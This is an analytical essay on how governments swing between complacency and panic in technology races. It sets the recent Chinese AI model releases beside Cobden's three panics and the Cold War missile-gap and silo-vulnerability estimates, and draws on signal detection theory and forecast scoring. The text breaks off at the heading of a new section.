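# Complacency and panic in great-power technology competition, and how to hold steady objectives in AI

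## What the pattern is and how to recognise it

Governments that compete over a technology tend to misjudge their position. They do too little while they believe they are ahead, and do too much or act too fast when a rival surprises them. Writers on politics and war have described this habit since at least the nineteenth century, mostly in connection with armaments. The technology is now artificial intelligence, and the main competitors are the United States and China.

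The history of the word "Sputnik" outlines the pattern. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, a 184-pound satellite, into orbit. It did little except beep over the radio, but the American government, afraid of falling behind, responded with an expensive crash programme, as Rampell (2025) recounts in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model called R1, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post that Fortune (2025) reproduced. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, had made the same comparison more than two weeks earlier, according to Albergotti (2025) in *The real DeepSeek revelation*. That June, ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025) asked seven contributors where the next Sputnik moment would come from.

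A year after R1, the mood had turned. In *DeepSought*, the technology writer Siegler described a Sputnik moment "that sputtered", while allowing that it had been a bit of a wake-up call. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3, and several prominent commentators used the phrase again, according to Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers*. The analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026), called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one over DeepSeek.

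None of this shows that any government overreacted. Officials can respond sensibly while investors and columnists panic, or panic themselves while the public pays no attention. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of overreaction that doesn't depend on how much alarm people expressed.

### Judging a response by the evidence of the day

Panic, or overreaction, is a response larger or faster than the best evidence available at the time justified. Complacency, or underreaction, is a response smaller or slower than that evidence justified. Both words describe what a government does, not how its officials feel or talk. A frightened minister who signs a sensible order has not panicked, and a government that makes urgent speeches without funding any action can still be complacent.

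"Available" information includes anything the government could have learned with reasonable effort, whether or not officials had read it. Albergotti notes that specialists had been watching DeepSeek with admiration for most of a year before R1, so a ministry surprised by R1 could not claim that nobody knew. The benchmark excludes information that reasonable effort would not have uncovered, such as a rival's well-kept secrets. The line is blurry, and people will disagree about where it falls in a given case.

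Outcomes are a poor way to judge a single decision, though most people judge alarms by them, as Siegler's joke does. If a threat has a one-in-three chance of being real, precautions against it will look foolish two times out of three. A response that works can also remove the evidence that it was needed. If a country builds defences and its rival then gives up the idea of attacking, the record shows costly defences and no attack, just as it would if the defences had been needless. Similarly, a government that ignored a good warning and was lucky looks wise. Outcomes do help in judging forecasters over many cases. If the threats to which an agency gives a 30% chance come true about 30% of the time, its estimates deserve some trust, whatever happened in any one case.

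So judging an episode requires establishing what was known at the time, what response that knowledge justified, and what the government did.

To see how the test works, suppose a country's analysts estimate that it leads a rival in AI by eight months, and the rival then releases a model that looks only three months behind. The analysts now think there is a 30% chance that the gap is three months and a 70% chance that it is still eight. If it is three months and the country has done nothing, they expect cyberattacks that cost it $100 billion. If it is eight, they expect none. A programme to protect banks and power grids would cost $10 billion and prevent half the damage, while a crash programme would cost $40 billion and prevent 80% of it. The table shows the chance of a three-month gap multiplied by the damage each option would prevent, both for these analysts and for others who saw the new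 model coming and put that chance at only 5%.

| Chance that the gap is three months | Response | Cost | Expected damage prevented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Protection programme | $10 billion | $15 billion | Justified |
| 30% | Crash programme | $40 billion | $24 billion | Panic |
| 30% | Nothing | $0 | $0 | Complacency |
| 5% | Protection programme | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | Panic |
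| 5% | Nothing | $0 | $0 | Justified |

Whether a response was panic or complacency does not depend on how events turn out. If the analysts gave 30% and the gap turns out to have been eight months all along, the $10 billion bought nothing, but spending it was still a strong response without panic. If the gap instead turns out to be three months, the crash programme saves $80 billion for $40 billion, but it was still panic, and the good result was luck. In the 5% case, a government that does nothing is calm without being complacent, even if the attacks come.

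A programme of the right size can still be an overreaction if it starts too early, so its timing needs a separate check. Suppose a six-week test would settle how large the gap is, no attack could come sooner, and the protection programme would lose nothing by starting after the test. Committing the $10 billion on the first day is worth $5 billion on average. Waiting, and spending only if the test confirms the three-month gap, is worth $12 billion on average (a 30% chance of spending $10 billion to save $50 billion).

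The release of Kimi K3 partly fit this pattern. On 16 July, the day of the release, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) included a caution that early test scores and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably the model did real work, and that outsiders could not inspect the model itself until 27 July. The next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Headline writers don't set policy, and developers could already try K3 through Moonshot's service, but an official who acted on the second headline would have done so ten days before anyone outside the company could inspect the model.

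Real governments almost never have numbers as clean as the invented ones. Better numbers would also not fully settle the second question, about what the knowledge justified, because people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about how much risk a country should live with. That disagreement was the central issue in an argument in Britain in 1862.

### Cobden, Tocqueville and Kennan

Richard Cobden was a British politician, best known for his campaign for free trade. Cobden, in *The three panics*, a pamphlet of 1862, went through three bouts of British alarm about France: one in 1847–48, one in 1851–53 and one that came to a head in 1859, after the French had begun to build an armoured warship, *La Gloire*. Cobden's case was that all three were baseless. Neither King Louis Philippe nor Louis Napoleon, later emperor, had any intention of invading, French ministers had joked about the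 English and their fears, and Britain had spent enormous sums in response. Lord Welby's preface to *The Political Writings of Richard Cobden* (1903) puts spending on the army and navy at £16 million in 1850 and £26 million in 1864, both of which Cobden thought excessive. (Britain also fought the Crimean War between those dates, so the rise does not measure panic alone.)

The Spectator's review of *The Three Panics* that April granted most of the facts but held that Cobden had missed the point. The reviewer argued that the alarm of 1859 was about what the French ruler could do, whatever he intended, and that a country that is safe only because its neighbour is peaceable depends on that neighbour. The public would not accept Cobden's principle, "We must consent to incur some risk". The reviewer did not defend all the spending, and called the fortifications on the island of Alderney, which had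 cost a million pounds and would cost two million more, "pure and simple waste".

Cobden's case is weaker on the three-part test than it first looks. A cabinet in 1859 could count French ships much more easily than it could judge the Emperor's intentions, and it could not have used anecdotes that surfaced later. The reviewer's standard is also flawed. If a rival's power is enough to justify a response, whatever the rival wants, then every increase in that power justifies another response, and the standard provides no stopping point.

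In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who studied the United States in the 1830s, argued that democracy is better suited to "an occasional effort of remarkable vigor" than to long endurance, and that in foreign affairs it is unable "to persevere in a design". He reasoned that enthusiasm gets people to accept danger and expense at the start, but only a clear view of the purpose keeps them going, and democracies often lack one. His evidence was the War of Independence, which began with extraordinary zeal, but as it dragged on the treasury stood empty and few recruits came forward. He thought aristocracies were far steadier, though he conceded that a king's resolve can be shaken too. He also credited democracies with the ability to repair their mistakes, provided they survive long enough.

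George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union, wondered whether a democracy was like a prehistoric monster with "a brain the size of a pin", in a passage that Suri's *George Kennan* dates to five years after the Second World War. The monster lies in the mud and ignores its surroundings until someone practically whacks its tail off, and then it thrashes about so blindly that it wrecks much of its own habitat along with its enemy. Cobden wrote about alarm and Tocqueville mainly about fatigue, but Kennan's comparison suggests that inattention and fury are linked, since a creature that notices nothing small will react only to something large. He blamed public participation in foreign policy, because the executive felt bound to follow short-term shifts in public opinion, which he thought was emotional and easily led astray.

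Tocqueville and Kennan both blame democracy. Marx, in *The Invasion Panic in England*, written in November 1859, instead blamed governments, for which a well-managed panic was "a great resource" because frightened people forget about political reform. The Spectator's reviewer denied this and said that the public had pushed a reluctant government. Britain was also not yet a democracy. Welby describes it as ruled by the middle class, with the vote confined to householders above a property threshold, yet it had three panics by Cobden's count. China's one-party government offers a harder test of the claim. If its technology policy swings as well, competitive elections cannot be the whole cause.

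### What there is to count in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that when Moonshot launched K3, it compared the model with Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, which was then the most advanced model widely available. American companies mostly sell access to their best models and keep the models themselves private. But K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run or modify it on their own machines.

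Running K3, however, takes a lot of compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. The full version has 2.8 trillion parameters and requires a cluster of chips from the American company Nvidia costing several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). This need for compute is part of why chips matter so much in the rivalry. Washington has used export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, to keep advanced AI chips from China, hoping to slow technology that could strengthen the Chinese military, as Liu (2026) explains in *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*.

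Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models, which Moonshot has denied. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic accepts that the technique has legitimate uses, but objects to competitors using it to acquire abilities with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them.

American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile stock around 1960, but missiles can be counted, so there was a correct number. AI capability has no comparable unit. Within a day of its release, K3 ranked first for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) with the evaluation company Arena, but it came third on an index of general ability from another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, TNW reported. Both results can be right, so an official could cite the coding ranking to sound the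 alarm or the index to justify relaxing.

Analysts often express the capability gap in time instead, asking how many months ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one now. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months. Such figures are easy to grasp, but they are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and a three-month lag represents a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

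A model's scores also leave out much of what a government would want to know. If Moonshot did rely on distillation, K3 is no less useful today, but it is weaker evidence that the company could reach the next level without an American model to learn from. Moonshot has not disclosed what hardware it used, the Los Angeles Times notes, so outsiders cannot easily tell from K3 how much the chip restrictions are hurting. A country can also use a rival's model, which it cannot normally do with a rival's missiles. O'Brien (2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, switched to K3 for many everyday tasks within days of its launch. Counting K3 only as a Chinese gain omits its benefit to users like him.

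## How estimates of a rival swing from too high to too low

A government can react in proportion to a rival's advance only if it knows roughly how large the advance is. American estimates of Soviet missiles, unlike estimates of AI capability, can be checked afterwards, because analysts could eventually count the missiles and the American government has declassified many of its old estimates. Those estimates were far too high around 1960 and too low for most of the following decade. They were too high again in the late 1970s, though by then the errors were mostly about how good the missiles were.

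### The missile gap

In August 1957, a few weeks before Sputnik, Moscow announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. That November the American intelligence agencies concluded, in a joint forecast called a National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. People called the supposed shortfall the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

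The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traced the figure of 500 to a scare about Soviet bombers that predated the missiles. In the mid-1950s, Air Force Intelligence tried to work out how many long-range bombers a factory in Moscow could build. Its analysts calculated the floor space from German aerial photographs taken during the Second World War. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts and that output would rise along the learning curve that American aircraft companies used to predict how production speeds up with practice. Then they added a second factory, which the Soviets had not built. The total came to about 500 bombers, roughly the number the Soviets would need for a thorough attack on the United States, according to American targeting studies.

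CIA economists refuted this forecast using the bombers' tail numbers. American attachés had photographed bombers with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. But the Soviets launched Sputnik while the CIA and the Air Force were still arguing, and by Kaplan's account Air Force Intelligence then forecast 500 ICBMs instead of 500 bombers.

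Over the next two years the forecast slipped, mainly because the Soviets tested fewer missiles than expected. In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts learned that the Soviets had carried out 15 new tests since the previous November, not the 20 to 30 it had expected. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, as Parkinson and Potter (2011) recount in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a once-secret history by two CIA analysts. The agencies accepted this in their next forecast, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the United States Intelligence Board approved in February 1960, but they still expected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961.

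The true number was four. The table sets the main forecasts beside the launchers that American analysts eventually established had existed.

| Date of forecast | Soviet ICBM launchers expected | For when | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 (missiles) | End of 1962 | 38 in mid-1962, 91 in mid-1963 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | 200, 400 or 700, depending on the agency | Mid-1963 | 91 |
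| June 1961 | 50–100 | Mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | The time of writing | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | Mid-1963 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high, and its range was much too narrow. Every agency on the board agreed that more than 200 launchers was unlikely, and the most sceptical, the Army and Navy, still expected about 140. Nobody allowed for fewer than 100, although nobody had yet found an operational launch site. By August the Army and Navy had lowered their forecast for mid-1961 to about 50, so a much lower reading of the same evidence was at least possible.

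### What the analysts could not see

In 1960 the agencies knew a fair amount about Soviet missile tests from radar and intercepted signals, but almost nothing about deployment. The Soviet Union was closed to most foreign travel. The U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of the country, and President Eisenhower had once stopped its flights for sixteen months to avoid provoking Moscow. That April a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites. It could confirm only one, the known test range at Tyuratam, and listed four others as possible. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph some of the suspected sites, and the flights ended.

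Analysts filled gaps in the evidence about Soviet missiles with American experience and guesses about Soviet aims. Air Force Intelligence estimated the floor space of missile factories from U-2 photographs and again applied a learning curve. In the February 1960 forecast, the low figures matched the output of one Soviet factory and the high figures matched the output of two. The United States Intelligence Board also acknowledged that its central judgement rested partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American air bases and missile sites. The forecast of Soviet strength therefore depended on American plans and on what American officers would have wanted in Moscow's position.

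The same kind of analogy could have led to a much lower estimate. American missile contractors told the CIA what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. From this, Roland Inlow, who led the agency's missile branch, calculated that a Soviet force of the expected size would require up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. Nobody could find signs of an effort that large. The lack of evidence baffled the CIA's analysts, according to Parkinson and Potter, while the Air Force concluded that American spying was missing it. An executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, had gone further in 1958. The CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests, and Convair's experience was that a missile needed at least twenty before it was ready. He trusted the official forecast, which turned out to be wrong, that 100 Soviet missiles would be ready by 1959 or 1960, so he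 decided that the CIA's count must be wrong.

How much a lack of evidence should count depends on how hard anyone has looked. Suppose the Soviets had 160 missiles ready, in 20 complexes of eight launchers each, scattered at random over the likely areas. If American cameras had covered a tenth of those areas, the chance of missing all 20 complexes would be about 12%, so finding nothing would be only a reason to doubt that the missiles existed. If the cameras had covered half, the chance would be about one in a million.

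The American estimate of Soviet missile strength fell in 1961, after satellites had begun photographing the Soviet Union. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together, according to Bird and Bird. By September 1961 U.S. intelligence agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they had found three new complexes, all unfinished. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, had also told them that spring that the missile gap was a hoax. The United States Intelligence Board's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to 10–25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and said about 50, arguing in part that an aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial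 missile force.

The photographs also helped explain the mistake. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable, but it was enormous and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The board now believed that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. American analysts had seen the tests continue and reasonably inferred that large-scale deployment would follow. The Soviets ended up with four launchers for the big missile, all at one complex.

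While the agencies overestimated the number of missiles that could reach America, they underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. In February 1960 the board expected 250 launchers for the shorter-range missiles by mid-1963. By October 1963 American intelligence had identified about 675 launch positions.

### The decade of low estimates

With far better information, the agencies then began to underestimate the ICBM force as well. The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) predicted 400 to 700 operational launchers by mid-1969 and judged that Moscow did not seem to be trying to match the number of American missiles and bombers. Soviet archival figures in Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) show 1,254 ICBMs in 1970. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser,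 wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Soviets installed more than 250 silos a year from 1967 through 1969. Subtracting a year's construction at that rate from the 1970 figure leaves about 1,000, well above the predicted maximum of 700.

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, thought this was part of a pattern that almost everyone had missed. After the missile gap, many critics of American defence policy came to believe that Washington regularly exaggerated Soviet strength, armed in response and so drove the arms race. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter tested whether Washington had in fact regularly exaggerated. He collected every long-range prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that he could check by mid-1972 from the Secretaries of Defense's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972, including newly declassified figures. He left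 out short-term predictions that mostly concerned launchers already under construction, since those required little judgement. That left 51 predictions, nearly all with a low and a high figure.

| Type of weapon | Predictions | Midpoint above the actual number | High figure above the actual number | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
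| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Total | 51 | 2 | 9 | |

The low end of the predicted range never exceeded what the Soviets deployed. These percentages understate the error, because much of each predicted total was already in place or under construction when the Secretary made the prediction. Wohlstetter looked only at the additions the Secretaries had to forecast, and found that the Soviets added about three times as many ICBMs as the midpoints implied and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles. The predictions did not systematically improve over the decade.

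This is good evidence against the idea that Washington *always* overestimated, but weaker evidence of a general habit of underestimation. The 51 predictions came from two Defense Secretaries and mostly concerned the same few Soviet decisions, so a misjudgement of the ICBM build-up made in 1964 and repeated in 1965 and 1966 is counted several times. It is safer to treat the test as covering four weapons programmes, of which the forecasters got at least three substantially wrong.

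The journal that published the test printed three replies after Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"*. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, both arms control specialists, said he was attacking a straw man, since few analysts had claimed that the United States always overestimated the Soviets. They also objected that he had counted delivery vehicles and ignored what the vehicles could do. Officials had expected the Soviets to develop accurate missiles with several independently aimed warheads sooner than they did, so the total threat from Soviet ICBMs might not have been underestimated. Halperin and Stone added that Wohlstetter had left out Soviet missile defences and Chinese ICBMs. In 1967 the Secretary of Defense had said that China might test a long-range missile or launch a space vehicle before the end of the year, but Halperin and Stone dated its first missile test to 1973.

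Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who was generally more worried about Soviet power, recalled that American analysts in the early 1960s had at one point predicted about 2,000 long-range Soviet missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. Nitze did not think the forecast had been foolish, and it may have been wrong partly because the United States acted on it. The Americans responded by putting multiple warheads on their missiles, which he believed persuaded the Soviets to abandon defences that would no longer work.

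The third reply came from the columnist Joseph Alsop, who claimed to have invented the phrase "missile gap". Alsop granted that the gap had turned out not to exist but still thought Eisenhower had been "fecklessly, even wickedly wrong" to do so little about it. By his count, about 30% of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960, so he argued that doing nothing meant accepting a 30% chance of national destruction. Alsop was right to judge Eisenhower by what was known in 1960, but the share of analysts who believe something is not the probability that it is true. Eisenhower also knew that the bomber gap had turned out to be an illusion, because he had asked his staff secretary to find out what had happened to it. And a missile gap would have been dangerous only if the Soviets were willing to take advantage of it.

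Kistiakowsky returned to the argument during the debate over the SALT II arms treaty, maintaining that officials had usually exaggerated the Soviet threat. But most of his examples were missile defences, and he conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the ICBM build-up for several years. These writers disagree less than their tone suggests, because Wohlstetter was right about the number of missiles and his critics were right about defences and multiple warheads.

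Wohlstetter also argued that a wrong estimate need not lead to a wrong response. A large enough threat can make a government give up, as when Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, decided against a full missile defence of American cities because the Soviets could overwhelm it. Low estimates can encourage spending too. In the 1950s the United States invested heavily in air defences partly because planners assumed they would not have to deal with ICBMs until the late 1960s.

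### The window of vulnerability

In the second half of the 1970s, the argument moved from how many missiles the Soviets had to what those missiles could hit. The Soviet Union had begun putting several independently aimed warheads on each of its large ICBMs. Many in Washington claimed that it would soon be able to destroy about 90% of America's land-based missiles in their silos with as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. The United States would not have an equivalent weapon until the mid-to-late 1980s, and people called the years in between the "window of vulnerability".

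Podvig later compared the American estimates with Soviet documents kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. American intelligence had the number of missiles right but overestimated their accuracy, which is measured as the radius of the circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. For the first Soviet missiles with independently aimed warheads, deployed from 1974, the agencies originally estimated a radius of about 470 metres. In 1976 the government set up Team B, an outside panel, to reassess the intelligence, and after its criticisms the agencies generally assumed about 400 metres. The figure in the Soviet documents is 650 to 700 metres. For the improved versions that followed, the Americans estimated 220 to 280 metres and Soviet planners 350 to 400.

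An error of a hundred metres or so in estimating a missile's accuracy matters a great deal when the target is a concrete silo. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres (an invented figure, since the true one depends on the warhead and the silo). If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in both directions, the chance of landing that close is 1 − 0.5^((300/*r*)²), where *r* is the radius that contains half of the shots. With *r* at 250 metres, one warhead has a 63% chance of destroying the silo, and two have an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. With *r* at 400 metres, the figures are 32% and 54%. Estimating *r* at 250 metres when it is really 400 would therefore make an attack with two warheads per silo look close to a disarming strike, when each silo would have almost an even chance of surviving.

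The Americans also greatly overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. They thought the silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch, and some estimates were as high as 15,000 to 25,000. The strongest were built for 1,500, and about 40% of all the silos were built for 150 or less. Together these errors produced a 1978 estimate that no more than about 17 of America's 1,000 silo-based missiles would survive a Soviet attack in 1988, while about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silos would survive an American one. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviets barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited them with a decade earlier.

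Nobody in Washington had Kataev's papers in 1978, so the error alone does not show that the alarm was unreasonable. But evidence available at the time counted against it. The agencies' estimate before Team B, which was closer to the truth, implied that the Soviets would probably not have a serious ability to destroy silos until the mid-to-late 1980s. The agencies also estimated that even if the Soviets destroyed every American silo, American submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70% of the Soviet economy in return.

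Satellites did not prevent this overestimate. They were good at finding silos but much worse at showing how far a warhead would miss its target or how much pressure a silo's concrete lid could take. Measurements of the AI gap between the United States and China have a similar problem, since it is easier to see that a model exists than to determine what it can reliably do.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

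An agency with poor evidence will inevitably make some mistakes, but it can choose which kind it makes more often. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, describes this choice precisely.

Suppose an agency scores each set of clues about a rival by how threatening it looks. Even when there is no real threat, rumours, boasts and faulty readings make the scores vary. Suppose these scores follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that scores from a real threat follow a curve of the same shape with an average of 1. The two curves overlap heavily, so a score of 0.7 could easily come from either.

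The agency now picks a warning threshold and raises the alarm whenever the score exceeds it. With the threshold at 0.5, halfway between the averages, it catches 69% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 31% of harmless cases. If critics attack the agency for missing a threat, it can lower the threshold to 0, which catches 84% of threats but raises a false alarm in half of harmless cases. If critics then complain about false alarms, it can raise the threshold to 1.5, which cuts false alarms to 7% of harmless cases but catches only 31% of threats.

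The agency could instead improve its evidence, for example by launching satellites. Suppose this moves the two averages to 0 and 2, two standard deviations apart, with the threshold at 1.

| Distance between the averages | Threshold | Real threats caught | False alarms | Errors in 100 real threats and 100 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% | 66 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 62 |
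| 1 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 76 |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 32 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better evidence lets the agency keep the low threshold's 84% hit rate while cutting the false alarm rate from 50% to 16%.

This does not mean that every threshold is equally good. The best one depends on what the errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, given everything the agency knows. Raising the alarm costs something only if there is no threat, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. The agency should therefore raise the alarm when

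*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a missed threat does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the agency should warn of any threat that has more than a 20% chance of being real.

To turn this into a threshold on the scores, one also needs to know how common real threats are. For two normal curves whose averages are a distance *d* apart, the best threshold is

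*d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln(odds against a threat × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose half of all cases are real threats and a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm. With the curves one standard deviation apart, the best threshold is about −0.9. The agency then catches 97% of threats but raises a false alarm in 81% of harmless cases, and its customers will probably stop listening. With the curves two standard deviations apart, the best threshold is about 0.3, and the agency catches 95% of threats with false alarms in 38% of harmless cases. If only one case in five is a real threat, the rarity of threats exactly offsets the greater harm of a miss, and the best threshold with the curves one standard deviation apart returns to 0.5.

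An agency has good reason to move its threshold for warning of a threat when the harm from misses or false alarms changes, when threats become more or less common, or when its evidence improves. One embarrassing mistake is usually not a good reason, because even the best threshold produces some misses and some false alarms.

### The beta-shift cycle

The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers argue in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that intelligence agencies move their threshold for reporting a threat in response to embarrassment. When an agency is criticized for missing a threat, it lowers its threshold and starts producing false alarms. Critics then blame it for the false alarms, so it raises the threshold, which makes another miss more likely. Tetlock and Mellers call this the beta-shift cycle, after the usual symbol for the threshold in signal detection theory. Their recent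 examples are the failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, followed by the false conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

Hindsight makes the blame harsher than it should be, because people who know that something happened tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. Tetlock and Mellers expect an agency in this position to focus on defending past judgements and to avoid clear forecasts, because vague ones are harder to attack. That would make it more difficult to learn from errors and so improve the evidence.

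US estimates of Soviet missiles look like a clear example of this cycle. They were too low before Sputnik, too high during the missile gap, and too low again in the 1960s as forecasters overcorrected. Wohlstetter described roughly this pattern almost four decades before it had a name. He wrote that when forecasters' errors are publicly exposed, "the spectacle encourages a swing to the opposite extreme". He added that the overestimates after Sputnik were a reaction to an earlier underestimate of how soon the Soviets could test an ICBM.

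A high estimate followed by a low one counts as a beta-shift cycle only if blame moved the threshold and the change went beyond what new evidence would justify. The sharp fall of 1961 does not qualify, because it came from satellite photographs and a well-placed spy. The start of the missile gap also fits badly. The bomber gap had just turned out to be a false alarm, which should have made the agencies more cautious about the next warning, yet they issued the same number again for a different weapon. However, the bomber error was exposed largely in secret, so public blame had little chance to influence the agencies.

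The underestimates after 1961 fit this explanation better. They followed a famous embarrassment and persisted while the evidence improved. But Wohlstetter also gave another explanation. Many American strategists believed that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few enemy cities, and they assumed that the Soviets agreed. In 1965 McNamara said he saw no indication that Moscow wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. An analyst who shared the strategists' view would have predicted a small force even without fearing blame. The Soviets also may not yet have decided how many missiles to build when the board made its forecast in 1963. Kistiakowsky guessed that the Soviets' humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 prompted the build-up, but admitted the reasons remained unclear.

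The agencies also made opposite errors at the same time, which is even harder to explain with a single threshold. In 1960 they overestimated ICBMs and underestimated the missiles aimed at Europe. A few years later they underestimated ICBMs and overestimated missile defences. Halperin and Stone proposed a different pattern, in which Americans were slow to believe that the Soviets could invent something, then too quick to assume that they could mass-produce it, and finally surprised at how long they kept producing it. This pattern explains the sequence of ICBM errors at least as well as blame does, but it doesn't explain why the agencies underestimated the missiles aimed at Europe.

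The episode after Team B may be the closest to a real beta shift. After the panel criticised the agencies for underrating Soviet missiles, the agencies moved their estimate of the missiles' accuracy from 470 to about 400 metres, which was further from the truth. The missile record as a whole mostly resembles the cycle but doesn't demonstrate it. To show that blame affected the estimates, historians would need something like drafts in which analysts shaded their numbers to avoid criticism, or cases where the same agency read similar evidence differently before and after a scandal.

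### Keeping score

Tetlock and Mellers propose replacing blame for single errors with a record of accuracy over many forecasts. Analysts would state probabilities, and the agency would score them against what happened. It could then use the scores to learn which ways of selecting, training and combining analysts improve forecasts. Stating probabilities also lets analysts estimate how likely a threat is while elected officials decide how much risk to accept, two questions that a warning mixes together. For disputes that remain, Tetlock and Mellers want rival camps to agree in advance on tests that could change their minds.

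The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. An analyst who gave the missile gap a 30% chance in 1960 would have scored 0.09, and one who gave it 90% would have scored 0.81. A single score is weak evidence of an analyst's judgment, because the 90% forecast would have scored 0.01 had the gap been real. Over hundreds of forecasts, an analyst who is always alarmed and one who is always relaxed will both score badly, and neither can improve just by switching to the other's bias.

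The paper acknowledged that nobody knew how much accuracy there was to gain, and it called most of the curves in its own diagrams speculative. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman has since provided some relevant evidence in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 national security officials and found that they were severely overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. Suppose a crash programme is worthwhile only if a threat has at least a 75% chance of being real. An official who feels 90% sure of the threat will approve the programme, even though the record of such judgements suggests that it should wait.

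The officials' errors also leaned towards false positives, meaning that they accepted false statements too readily. Such a statement could be alarming, or it could be reassuring, such as "the Soviets have stopped building missiles". This overconfidence could therefore feed both panic and complacency, depending on which claims are circulating. Encouragingly, about two minutes of training improved the officials' judgements.

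In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes found almost the reverse. They checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate on the whole. The analysts' main flaw was that they expressed more doubt than their record justified. The most likely reason for the difference is that Friedman's officials gave their own quick judgements, while the Canadian forecasts came from specialists writing finished reports on subjects they followed for a living. If that is right, a government may have well-judged forecasts and still swing between extremes, because the officials who act on them trust their own first impressions too much.

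## How attention, elections and lobbying enlarge alarm and ease

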